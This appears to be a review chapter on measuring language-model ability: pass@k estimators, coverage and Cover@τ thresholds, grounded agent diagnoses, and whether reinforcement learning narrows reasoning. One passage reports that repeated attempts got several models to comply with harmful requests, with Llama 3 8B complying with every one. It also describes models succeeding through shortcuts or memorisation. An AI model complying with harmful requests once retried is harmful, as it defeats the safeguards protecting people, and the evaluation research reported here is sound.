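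Harding and Sharadin describe two cases in which language models did well for the wrong reasons. BERT, an early language model, got high scores on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that it was largely relying on shortcuts, such as saying yes whenever the two sentences shared most of their words. This shortcut often gives the right answer, but it would also say that "the nurse thanked the teacher" follows from "the teacher thanked the nurse". BERT did much worse on examples the researchers designed so that the shortcuts would fail. In the other case, GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so its answers to them were poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

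Using a wrong method to reach a right answer matters mainly because the method will fail on other questions. Harding and Sharadin say that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, it would be fair to say that he can spot forgeries. A model that has memorised 23 + 34 = 57 always gets that question right but fails on sums it hasn't seen, so an evaluator who includes enough of those will see its luck in a low success rate. If a research problem has no obvious variants, the evaluator has to look at how the model reached its answer instead.

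### Checking how a model reached its answer

In 2025 Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@k, a measure that includes such a check. It modifies pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs succeeds. Under CoT-Pass@k, an output succeeds only if both its final answer and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out first, are correct. If 10 of 100 runs reach the right integer but only 4 of those use valid steps, the estimated success probability for one run falls from 10 to 4 percent.

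This makes verification much harder. A simple program can compare two integers, but checking an argument takes an expert or another model, and both make mistakes. The written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer.

For agents that work with software tools, evaluators can instead check what the agent looked at. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tested whether agents could find faults in systems that process business data. In one example, a dashboard shows a daily revenue of $124 million when it should show $127 million, because a table of exchange rates several steps earlier is out of date. The agent has to name the faulty table. Kwok and colleagues planted the faults themselves, so they knew the cause and the chain of evidence leading to it. They called a correct diagnosis grounded if the agent had opened at least half of the items in that chain. If one agent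 blamed the exchange rates after tracing the error back through the payments, and another did so after reading only the dashboard and a log, only the first diagnosis would be grounded.

Kwok and colleagues ran seven leading models twice on each of 64 fault-diagnosis tasks. The models named the right cause 48 percent of the time on average, but 15 to 23 percent of their correct diagnoses, depending on the model, were ungrounded. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 69 percent of runs and both right and grounded in 59 percent. If the ability to diagnose such faults required success in 60 percent of runs, this model would have it only if ungrounded answers counted as successes.

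But an ungrounded correct diagnosis isn't always a lucky one. All 75 of them came from tasks in which the system had reported an error. None of the 105 correct diagnoses of faults without an error message, such as the one behind the wrong revenue figure, were ungrounded. In an earlier trial, GPT-5 found every fault caused by renaming a column, and 92 percent of those answers were ungrounded, apparently because the error message named the column. A mechanic who reads a fault code and replaces the right part hasn't made a lucky guess, though this method will fail him when the code is misleading or missing.

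The measure can also be wrong in both directions. It accepts only one chain of evidence per task, so in seven of the 64 tasks an agent could follow a legitimate shorter route and still fall below half. An agent that opens every file and then guesses would count as grounded, because the measure records what the agent inspected, not what it used.

There is some evidence that better investigation goes with better answers. Kwok and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, with a reward for inspecting the relevant evidence when its answer was correct. On a separate set of about 500 test runs, the share of its correct diagnoses that were ungrounded fell from 16 to 5 percent, and its accuracy rose from 29 to 37 percent.

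## Code generation and the pass@k measure

Computer programs are easier to check than mathematical arguments, because anyone can run a program to see whether it works. A programmer can therefore ask a model for 100 versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests, even if most of the others fail. Pass@k measures how often this strategy works when the programmer asks for k versions. Chen, Tworek and colleagues used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) to evaluate Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on 159 gigabytes of public Python code.

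### From one sample to a hundred

Chen and colleagues wrote the 164 programming problems in HumanEval by hand, because Codex's training code already contained solutions to many published problems. For each problem, the model gets a function's name, its inputs and a description of what it should do, and has to write the code. One problem is to add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because programmers count positions from zero.

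Each problem has an average of 7.7 unit tests, each of which runs the function on a particular input and compares the result with the expected one. An output counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Many earlier evaluations instead measured how closely the model's text matched a reference solution. But a correct program can be written in many ways, and Chen and colleagues found that Codex's wrong programs often matched the reference more closely than its correct ones.

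The largest Codex model solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one sample each, 46.8 percent with 10 and 72.3 percent with 100 (the Codex paper's abstract gives 70.2). GPT-3, a general language model, solved none with one sample. A later OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, solved 47 percent with one sample and 92 percent with 100, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023).

These averages cover problems with very different success rates. Codex wrote correct code with probability 0.9 for adding 1 to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers, and 0.005 for decoding text whose letters had been rotated in groups of three.

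### The formula and its estimator

If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Because the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one succeeds in every other case, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 100 tries, Codex is almost certain to solve the problem where p is 0.17 and has a 39 percent chance of solving the one where p is 0.005.

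A benchmark's score is the average of pass@k over its tasks, which isn't the same as putting the average p into the formula. If Codex had a success probability of 0.288 on every HumanEval problem, it would have solved 97 percent of them with ten samples. It solved only 47 percent, because its successes were concentrated on the easier problems.

To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples for each task, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated

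1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain only failures. Suppose that two samples out of ten are correct and we want pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five samples from ten, and 56 of them use only the eight failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778.

Putting the observed rate c/n into the formula for pass@k gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.672, in this example. This shortcut is equivalent to drawing five samples from the ten with replacement, so the same failure could be drawn five times, whereas each of five real attempts would be a new chance to succeed.

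If p is 0.2, the shortcut is too low on average, even though its answer here, 0.672, is exactly right. Two successes is only the most likely result of ten runs. One success would lower the shortcut's answer by 0.26, while three would raise it by only 0.16, so the errors don't cancel out. Over many repetitions of the ten runs, the shortcut would average 0.594 and the estimator 0.672. The estimator is right on average because any five different runs are five independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)⁵.

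The shortcut's bias shrinks as n grows, so a developer who used it could make a model look better just by drawing more samples. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k.

The pass@k estimator is right on average but can still be very noisy. If the number of runs per task, n, equals k, it gives each task a score of 1 if any run succeeded and 0 if none did, which discards information about how many runs succeeded. Hariri and colleagues point out that pass@k often ranks models inconsistently when there are few trials.

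### No successes in n runs

When every run fails, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k up to n. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this doesn't mean p is zero. The usual estimate of the standard error is also zero, so the result can look perfectly precise.

If a model fails all n runs, we can still put an upper bound on p. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 100 failures in 100 runs, we can say with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 3 percent. If p were higher, the model would fail all 100 runs less than one time in 20.

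Researchers often take a run of failures to show more than this. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, call a training question too difficult for a model, and beyond its current capability, when all the model's sampled responses fail. This suits their training method, which learns by comparing better responses with worse ones and gets nothing from a group that all failed. But if all eight responses in a group failed, p could still be as high as 31 percent.

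Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use the 3/n rule to define inability. They treat a task as beyond a model if p is below 0.023, the upper limit the rule gives after 128 failures in 128 runs. They count the model as capable if p is at least 0.125, an average of at least one success in eight tries, and treat values in between as a transitional zone. This gap is sensible, since few people would want one extra success to change the verdict from "can't" to "can".

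The lower threshold Wang and colleagues use is harder to defend. In one of their examples, a model gets each of a problem's five steps right 30 percent of the time, so it has a 0.24 percent chance of solving the whole problem. They say that such a model appears incapable of solving it, and they hold that failure despite exhaustive sampling shows a lack of capability. But 128 runs are not exhaustive, since the same model would have a 91 percent chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries. The 128 failures are good evidence that p is low, but someone still has to decide how low p can be before the model counts as incapable.

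### Up to ten thousand tries

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested how far repeated sampling could go. They generated up to 10,000 outputs per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct output. Three of their results were:

| Model | Problems | Coverage with one sample | Coverage with many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (faults in real software) | 15.9 percent | 56 percent with 250 |
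| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02 percent | 7.1 percent with 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M | MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.27 percent | 57 percent with 10,000 |

With 250 tries per problem, a weaker model solved more of SWE-bench Lite than the best single-attempt system at the time, which solved 43 percent. Repeated sampling could also save money. The DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of the problems with five tries at each, for a total of $10.80, while GPT-4o solved 24 percent with one try at each, for $39.

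Pythia-160M's result is less impressive than it looks. The model was tiny even in 2024, and the evaluation checked only its final answer. Many answers in MATH are short numbers, and a model that writes the right number by chance once in 1,000 tries is almost certain to write it at least once in 10,000. Passing a set of unit tests by guessing is much harder, and none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems. The models may also have seen too little code in training, as Brown and colleagues suspect.

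There is evidence that a stronger model's correct answers are mostly not guesses. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to school mathematics problems, and judged it sound in more than 90 percent of cases. They read 15 answers to problems that the model solved in at most one try out of ten. Eleven had valid reasoning, one didn't, and the other three came from a problem whose official answer was wrong.

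### Why the average improves slowly

On a single task, the failure rate (1 − p)^k falls exponentially. If p is one half, ten more tries make failure about 1,000 times less likely. But Brown and colleagues found that average coverage usually improved much more slowly, roughly following a power law. Once failures are rare, this means each tenfold increase in tries divides the failure rate by about the same factor.

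*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the spread of success probabilities across tasks. If the probability of success on a task, p, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k tries is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). That is about 1 percent after 100 tries and 0.1 percent after 1,000. After k tries, a model has probably solved the tasks on which p is well above 1/k. Most of the remaining failures come from tasks on which p is around 1/k or lower, which make up about 1/k of an evenly spread set.

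More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average failure rate falls in proportion to k^(−b) for large k if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. When tasks are spread evenly, b is 1. When b is smaller, more tasks are nearly impossible for the model, so extra tries help less.

They checked this on Pythia models solving 128 MATH problems, and on repeated attempts to get several companies' models to comply with 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average failure rate usually followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. It complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, and had no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the decline.

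The slope of a coverage curve therefore depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes. Adding a few dozen very hard problems would flatten the curve without changing the model's chances on the others.

### Forecasting more tries than anyone has run

The estimator doesn't work when k is larger than n, because it's impossible to choose 1,000 different samples from a set of 100. But a company may want to know what will happen after a million tries, since its users may together make that many.

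The usual way to forecast pass@k for large k is to fit a power law to the estimates for small k and extend the line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise this method because it assumes independent data points, while the estimates for different k come from the same samples. Power laws also typically hold only for large k, where there are no data. Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, and choose the curve that best fits the observed counts of successes. They also draw more of their samples from the hardest tasks, which matter most when k is large. In tests against 10,000 real samples per problem, their forecasts were as good as or better than those of earlier methods.

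Every such forecast depends on an assumption about the hardest tasks. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n runs per task generally can't determine pass@k for any k above n, however many tasks there are. If p is a task's chance of success on each run, the success counts determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ across tasks, but pass@k for larger k also depends on higher powers.

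Suppose model C has a success probability of 0.25 on half of the tasks and 0.75 on the other half, while model D never solves 20 percent of the tasks and has a success probability of 0.625 on the rest. If we run every task twice, both models will succeed twice on about 31 percent of the tasks, once on 38 percent and never on 31 percent. Testing more tasks twice each wouldn't help to tell the models apart, but a third run of each task would start to reveal the difference. With 20 tries per task, C would solve 99.8 percent of the tasks and D only 80 percent.

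Singh and Singh used data released by Brown and colleagues to measure how much the number of runs per problem matters. The full data give an estimated failure rate of 3.1 percent for Llama-3-70B-Instruct after 1,000 tries on MATH problems. With only 16 runs per problem, even an unlimited number of similar problems would narrow that rate only to between 0.003 and 7.6 percent. With 64 runs, the range is 3.08 to 3.19 percent.

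Forecasts from a beta distribution can be badly wrong when a few tasks are very hard. On a set of school mathematics problems, the same model solved one problem only 13 times in 10,000 runs and every other problem more than 20 percent of the time. The beta forecast of the average failure rate after 1,000 tries was about 0.001 percent, but the actual rate was about 0.2 percent. Singh and Singh gave every problem the same number of runs, so the extra sampling of hard tasks that Kazdan and colleagues recommend might have improved the forecast.

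### Whether pass@k measures latent ability

Milletarì and Kundu observe that a large gap between pass@1 and pass@k shows that a model can produce solutions it doesn't produce consistently. This can be described as latent ability, as if the model already knew how to solve the problem and only needed more tries. Whether that description is right hardly matters to a programmer with good unit tests, because pass@100 is the probability that a system made up of the model, the tests and 100 tries solves the problem.

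Without a verifier, a programmer with 100 outputs doesn't know which of them work. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score when an oracle that knows the unit tests picks the best of k outputs. They tested a version of Codex with extra training on self-contained functions. It solved 37.7 percent of HumanEval problems with one sample each, and 77.5 percent when they used the unit tests to choose among 100. When they instead chose the output with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5 percent, so most of the gain from repeated sampling depended on the tests.

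Brown and colleagues found the same in mathematics. As the number of samples per MATH problem rose from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But the best score from majority voting, or from having another model grade the answers, rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

In mathematics, the verifier that measures coverage is often the answer key, and anyone who has the answer key doesn't need the model's answer. Unit tests are more useful because people can write them without knowing how to write the program, and the tests needn't be complete. On introductory problems from another benchmark, APPS, Codex solved 4 percent with one sample. When Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 samples and kept those that passed the three example tests in the problem statement, a sample from this filtered set was right 23 percent of the time. The full set of 1,000 contained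 a correct program for 25 percent of the problems, so filtering with three tests worked almost as well as always picking a correct program when there was one.

Flawed tests do more damage as k grows. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is correct, but the tests also pass 1 percent of the wrong ones. Among 1,000 outputs, about one correct program and ten wrong ones will pass. The model would almost always seem to solve the problem, but most of the passing programs would be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different verdicts on the same program. Tests can also be too strict. In CodeContests, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected programs listed as correct.

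The number of tries also needs a limit. As k grows, pass@k approaches 1 on every task where p is above zero. For UNIFORM, the program that picks its tokens at random, that would be nearly every task. But UNIFORM would need more tries than anyone could run, so its pass@100 on HumanEval would be practically zero. So pass@k can separate a model from a random generator only if k stays well below the number of tries the random generator would need.

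Even with a sensible k, the score doesn't show why the model succeeds so rarely. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's sound reasoning on problems it seldom solved is some evidence of an ability it uses unreliably, whereas Pythia-160M may mostly have been guessing. Pass@k also neither predicts nor limits performance after further training, as Milletarì and Kundu note.

Choosing k sets a threshold for p. If "the system can solve it" means that it has at least an even chance of solving it in k tries, p must be at least 50 percent when k is 1, about 0.7 percent when k is 100 and about 0.007 percent when k is 10,000. A model that solves a problem in 3 percent of its runs has a 95 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 runs. A programmer who can test 100 programs automatically may reasonably say that this model can solve the problem, but someone who has to check each program by hand may only have time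 for one or two.

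## Base models and reasoning models compared over many samples

The choice of k can also determine which of two models scores higher. Developers usually make a reasoning model by applying reinforcement learning to a base model, the language model that pretraining produces. When answers can be checked, the model attempts each problem several times, a verifier marks the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. This usually improves the success rate on the first try. But Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that with hundreds of tries, base models often solved more problems than the reasoning models made from them.

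### Ahead at one try, behind at hundreds

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics they used Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. Both models in each pair got the same prompts, the same sampling settings and up to 16,384 tokens per answer. They drew 128 samples per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the competition problems from AIME and AMC. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained counterpart at k = 128.

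They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others. They trained it with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each attempt relative to the model's other attempts at the same problem.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 percent | 69.1 percent |
| 150 | 25.1 percent | 68.3 percent |
| 300 | 27.1 percent | 66.6 percent |
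| 450 | 28.3 percent | 63.9 percent |

After 150 steps, the trained model solves only about seven fewer problems than the base model at 256 tries. Three of the other five algorithms tested left pass@256 slightly above the base model's, at 69.2 to 69.7 percent. These results are therefore better evidence that training adds very little at 256 tries than that it always lowers pass@256, though longer training with GRPO clearly did lower it somewhat.

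Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes the base model's existing solutions easier to find and doesn't teach it new ones. The base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts at each. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had sound reasoning, so these rare successes mostly weren't lucky guesses.

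Training can improve a model's results with one try but worsen them with 256 if it raises the probability of success on some problems and lowers it on others. Suppose a test has two problems, which the base model solves with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.02 per try, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0. The average success rate for one try rises from 16 to 45 percent. But with 256 tries, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

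### Whether the crossovers are real

The two curves can also appear to cross by chance. Because estimates for different k reuse the same outputs, separate error bars at each k can't establish a crossover. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) instead uses a single confidence band for the whole curve and requires strong evidence that the trained model is ahead at some k and behind at a larger one. Yang tested nine public models, including four from the original study, with token limits between 3,000 and 16,000. Only one met this standard, and only narrowly, and none did after a correction for the number of models tested.

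The token limit can create or hide a crossover, because base models tend to write longer answers and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. In one comparison with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the starting model hit the limit before finishing in 31 percent of its attempts and the trained model, DeepScaleR, in 12 percent, and the curves didn't cross. They crossed at 16,000 tokens, but not by enough to rule out chance. The evidence for a crossover was strong enough to rule out chance at 32,000 tokens.

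Yang then ran four trained models with the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems that weren't in DeepScaleR's training data. The two with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model after about 10 to 60 tries. The two with 7 billion didn't clearly fall behind in 128 tries. In a separate experiment, all four versions of a small model that Yang trained with GRPO fell behind after about 200 tries and were still behind at 4,096.

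The crossover therefore does happen in some small models, but many of the published examples are weak evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that such training "does not expand" what a model can do. Those pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 successes out of 30, so if the test had 30 problems, the conclusion depends on one of them.

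### The thresholds behind pass@k

Even a real crossover doesn't show which model can do more. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose comparing models by Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is at least τ. Plotting Cover@τ for every τ from 0 to 1 shows the share of tasks a model solves at or above each level of reliability.

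Pass@k turns out to be an average of Cover@τ over different thresholds. To see this, suppose that each try at a task draws a random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and succeeds if the number is at most p. Make k tries and sort the numbers from smallest to largest. At least m tries succeed exactly when the m-th smallest number is at most p. Call this number τ. The chance of at least m successes on a task is then the chance that τ ≤ p. For any given τ, the share of tasks with p ≥ τ is Cover@τ, so averaging over all the tasks gives

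P(at least m of k tries succeed) = the average of Cover@τ over the possible values of τ.

For τ to take a particular value, one of the k numbers must land there, with m − 1 numbers below it and k − m above. So τ has a probability density proportional to τ^(m−1) × (1 − τ)^(k−m), which means it follows the Beta(m, k − m + 1) distribution. Its mean is m/(k + 1), because k random points cut the line into k + 1 pieces with the same average length. Dragoi and colleagues prove the case m = 1, which is pass@k, and the general case is a standard fact about the binomial distribution.

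For pass@1, the threshold τ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 1/2. For pass@100, the mean is 1/101, or about 1 percent, and 95 percent of the weight falls on thresholds below 3 percent. Measures with similar means can still weight thresholds differently. Like pass@1, "at least 50 of 100 tries succeed" has a mean threshold of about one half, but nearly all its weight lies between 40 and 60 percent, while pass@1 gives a threshold of 5 percent as much weight as one of 50 percent.

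The crossover looks less strange when we put the mean threshold next to each k. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on the 500 problems of MATH-500:

| Tries (k) | Mean threshold | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 64.5 percent | 77.5 percent |
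| 4 | 20 percent | 83.8 percent | 84.6 percent |
| 8 | 11 percent | 88.2 percent | 86.6 percent |
| 64 | 1.5 percent | 94.0 percent | 91.0 percent |
| 256 | 0.4 percent | 96.2 percent | 93.0 percent |

The trained model can solve more of these problems if "can solve" means succeeding about half the time, but the base model can solve more if a 1 percent success rate is enough. Someone who gets one answer and can't check it is better off with the trained model, while someone with a good verifier and enough compute to draw many samples might do better with the base model. Readers who are told that "the base model can do more" without being told the threshold will probably expect it to solve more problems when they use it, and they would usually find the opposite.

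Because the identity expresses pass@k as an average of Cover@τ over thresholds, a model with the higher Cover@τ at every threshold also has the higher pass@k for every k. Two pass@k curves can therefore cross only if the Cover@τ curves cross too. The Cover@τ curves can cross without the pass@k curves crossing, since one model can have the higher pass@k for every k above 1 while another solves more tasks reliably.

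### Guessing among thirty answers

Low thresholds count guesses as successes when a problem has few possible answers. Dragoi and colleagues tested models on probability problems from OMEGA, a benchmark of computer-generated mathematics problems. The test had only 30 different answers. Their starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they call the base model although it had already been trained to follow instructions. With 8,192 tries per problem, its pass@k was 1.

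A program that picked one of the 30 answers at random would do the same. It would have a 1/30 chance of being right on each try, and so a 97 percent chance of being right at least once in 100 tries. But its Cover@τ would be 100 percent for thresholds up to 3.3 percent and zero above that. The starting model's coverage also fell quickly as the threshold rose to 20 percent. On a version of the test with problems unlike those in training, the model did well at thresholds under 1 percent, but its coverage dropped sharply by 2.5 percent.

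Dragoi and colleagues also measured coverage on integration problems and on five kinds of unfamiliar OMEGA problem. Of the trained models, the best overall used KL-Cov, a form of reinforcement learning that restrains the updates most likely to make a model's outputs less varied.

| Problems | Model | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Starting model | 49.7 percent | 55.7 percent | 39.7 percent |
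| Integration | KL-Cov | 58.6 percent | 62.0 percent | 56.3 percent |
| OMEGA | Starting model | 8.3 percent | 14.9 percent | 1.1 percent |
| OMEGA | KL-Cov | 28.3 percent | 33.6 percent | 23.3 percent |

On OMEGA, the starting model reliably solved almost none of the problems, while the KL-Cov model solved nearly a quarter of them at least 80 percent of the time. The ranking of the trained models also depends on the success-rate threshold. On the integration problems, ordinary GRPO had higher coverage than KL-Cov at a threshold of 0.2 (66.0 percent) but lower coverage at 0.8 (48.7 percent).

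Cover@τ excludes guessing only if τ is higher than a guesser's success rate. On a test with four options, random picks succeed 25 percent of the time and would pass a threshold of 0.2 on every question. Evaluators can also grade the reasoning to exclude guesses, as in CoT-Pass@k. Guessing can't explain the whole crossover, because Yue and colleagues also found it in programming, where guesses hardly ever pass the tests.

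### Two cut-offs and a five-step problem

Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning creates new capabilities. They count a model as incapable of solving a problem if its chance of success is below 0.023, and capable if the chance is at least 0.125. In their five-step example, training raises the chance of getting each step right from 30 to 70 percent. If the steps are independent, the chance of solving the whole problem rises from 0.3⁵ = 0.0024 to 0.7⁵ = 0.168. By these cut-offs, the model goes from incapable to capable, although it has only become better at steps it could already do.

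The experiment used four artificial algebra systems, one of them based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. The models were trained only on single operations, then tested on problems with two to five. Of the problems that the models had failed in all 128 runs before this training, 22.6 percent reached a success rate of at least 12.5 percent afterward. The average success rate on the problems that reached this threshold was about 60 percent.

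This is a large practical gain, but whether it counts as a new capability depends on the cut-offs, which follow from sampling budgets. If Wang and colleagues had used 1,280 runs instead of 128, their rule would have put the lower cut-off at 0.0023, and the untrained model, at 0.0024, would not have received the label. The upper cut-off assumes eight tries. The trained model has a 77 percent chance of at least one success in eight tries, but a single try fails five times out of six.

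The disagreement with Yue and colleagues is therefore partly about what it means to say that a model "could" solve a problem. Both sides could accept that p rose from 0.0024 to 0.168. One side would say that the base model could already solve the problem, because it would succeed given enough tries. The other would say that it couldn't, because nobody would see it succeed in 128 tries.

They still disagree about whether training extends what a model can do given many tries. In the five-step example, it does. If "can solve" means having at least an even chance of success in 1,000 tries, the untrained model can solve problems of up to six steps and the trained model can solve problems of up to 20. With the 0.125 cut-off, the limit rises from one step to five. The trained model is ahead either way because its p is higher on every problem. The curves can cross only if training lowers p on some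 problems. That also happened in the algebra experiments, where the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had done well before.

### Why rare solutions disappear

A model can lose its solution to a problem because it rarely produces that solution during training. In GRPO, a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, about 92 percent of groups of eight will contain no successes. Meanwhile, training to improve performance on other problems keeps changing the same weights, which may make the rare solution even rarer.

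*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) gives this explanation for the crossover, which it calls pass@k inversion. If this is right, the losses should fall on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves less than 10 percent of the time but has more than a 40 percent chance of solving at least once in 256 tries. To test this, Zhou changed the training for problems the base model had failed eight times out of eight. Instead of pushing for correct answers on these problems, the training kept the model's outputs close to the base model's. With this change, pass@256 on Omni-MATH was 73.0 percent, compared with 69.1 for the base model and 68.3 for ordinary GRPO. Pass@1 was also about 4 points higher than ordinary GRPO's.

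Zhou's scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal at both 1 and 256 tries, on two benchmarks, even though Zhou describes a different training set-up and presents the scores as new measurements. The paper also reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems but 201 problems of all kinds, which can't both be right if they count the same thing. The explanation is plausible, but this experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

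Yang's data suggest that a low success rate before training isn't enough to make a problem unsolvable afterward. The starting model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, it solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. Most hard problems that stayed solvable became easier, and the whole loss at large k came from the 2 to 3 percent of previously solved problems that the trained model never solved. On these, it usually repeated the same wrong answer. It failed on most of them even when Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

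In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proves that a loss is unavoidable under certain assumptions, including that training only changes how often the language model uses each of a fixed set of strategies. Suppose that induction solves six problems out of ten, algebra solves the other four, and the base model picks each strategy half the time. If training raises the use of induction to 90 percent, pass@1 rises from 50 to 58 percent. But with ten tries per problem, the base model solves 99.9 percent of the problems on average and the trained model 86 percent.

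The proof shows that if each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. This forces a crossover if the hardest problems can be solved only by strategies with below-average success rates overall. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it without doing worse on any problem. Liu says the theorem settles the question. But it assumes that training never improves a strategy itself, and a rise from 30 to 70 percent in the chance of getting a step right is such an improvement. The theorem explains how a crossover can arise, but doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general can't extend what a model can do.

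### Training that widens coverage

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims to raise the average p, which is pass@1, so it is no surprise that it sometimes neglects pass@256. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes raising the average logarithm of p instead. An increase from 1 to 2 percent then counts as much as one from 50 to 100, whereas ordinary training counts the second as 50 times more valuable. The logarithm can be written as

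log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …],

where (1 − p)^k is the chance that k tries all fail. Raising it therefore improves pass@k for every k, with weight 1/k. In practice the method uses only as many terms as the number of attempts allows. When a perfect verifier picked from repeated samples, it was up to 20 times as efficient as GRPO. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, instead penalise wrong answers more than they reward correct ones, and also report better pass@k.

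Total coverage can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. Chen and colleagues, who ran the MATH-500 comparison above, tracked the problems that their base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Some of the apparent gains may be due to chance, since a model with a 0.005 probability of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 28 percent of the time. But when they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

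A method based on this gives nearly all the weight to problems the model rarely solves. On AIME 2025 its pass@256 was 63.3 percent, against 53.3 percent for the base model, a difference of three problems out of 30. On the three larger benchmarks the method kept most of the gain in pass@1, but its pass@256 was no more than 0.4 points above the base model's. These results are good evidence that training doesn't have to narrow coverage, but much weaker evidence that training widens it.

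The clearest gains came when a teacher model supplied solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled each problem up to 256 times to find those a model could barely solve or not solve at all. They chose 20 problems near those limits, had a teacher model write solutions, trained the model on these, and then applied reinforcement learning. They repeated this process three times. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Two of the three benchmarks have only 30 problems each, but the gain is an average over five models, so it is unlikely to come from a few lucky answers.

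Yue and colleagues had already found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every k they tested. That fits their view that new solutions have to come from outside the model's own samples. Cai and colleagues' experiment can't refute this view, since a teacher supplied some of the solutions, but it suggests that very few teacher solutions may be enough.

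## Arithmetic problems answered by majority vote

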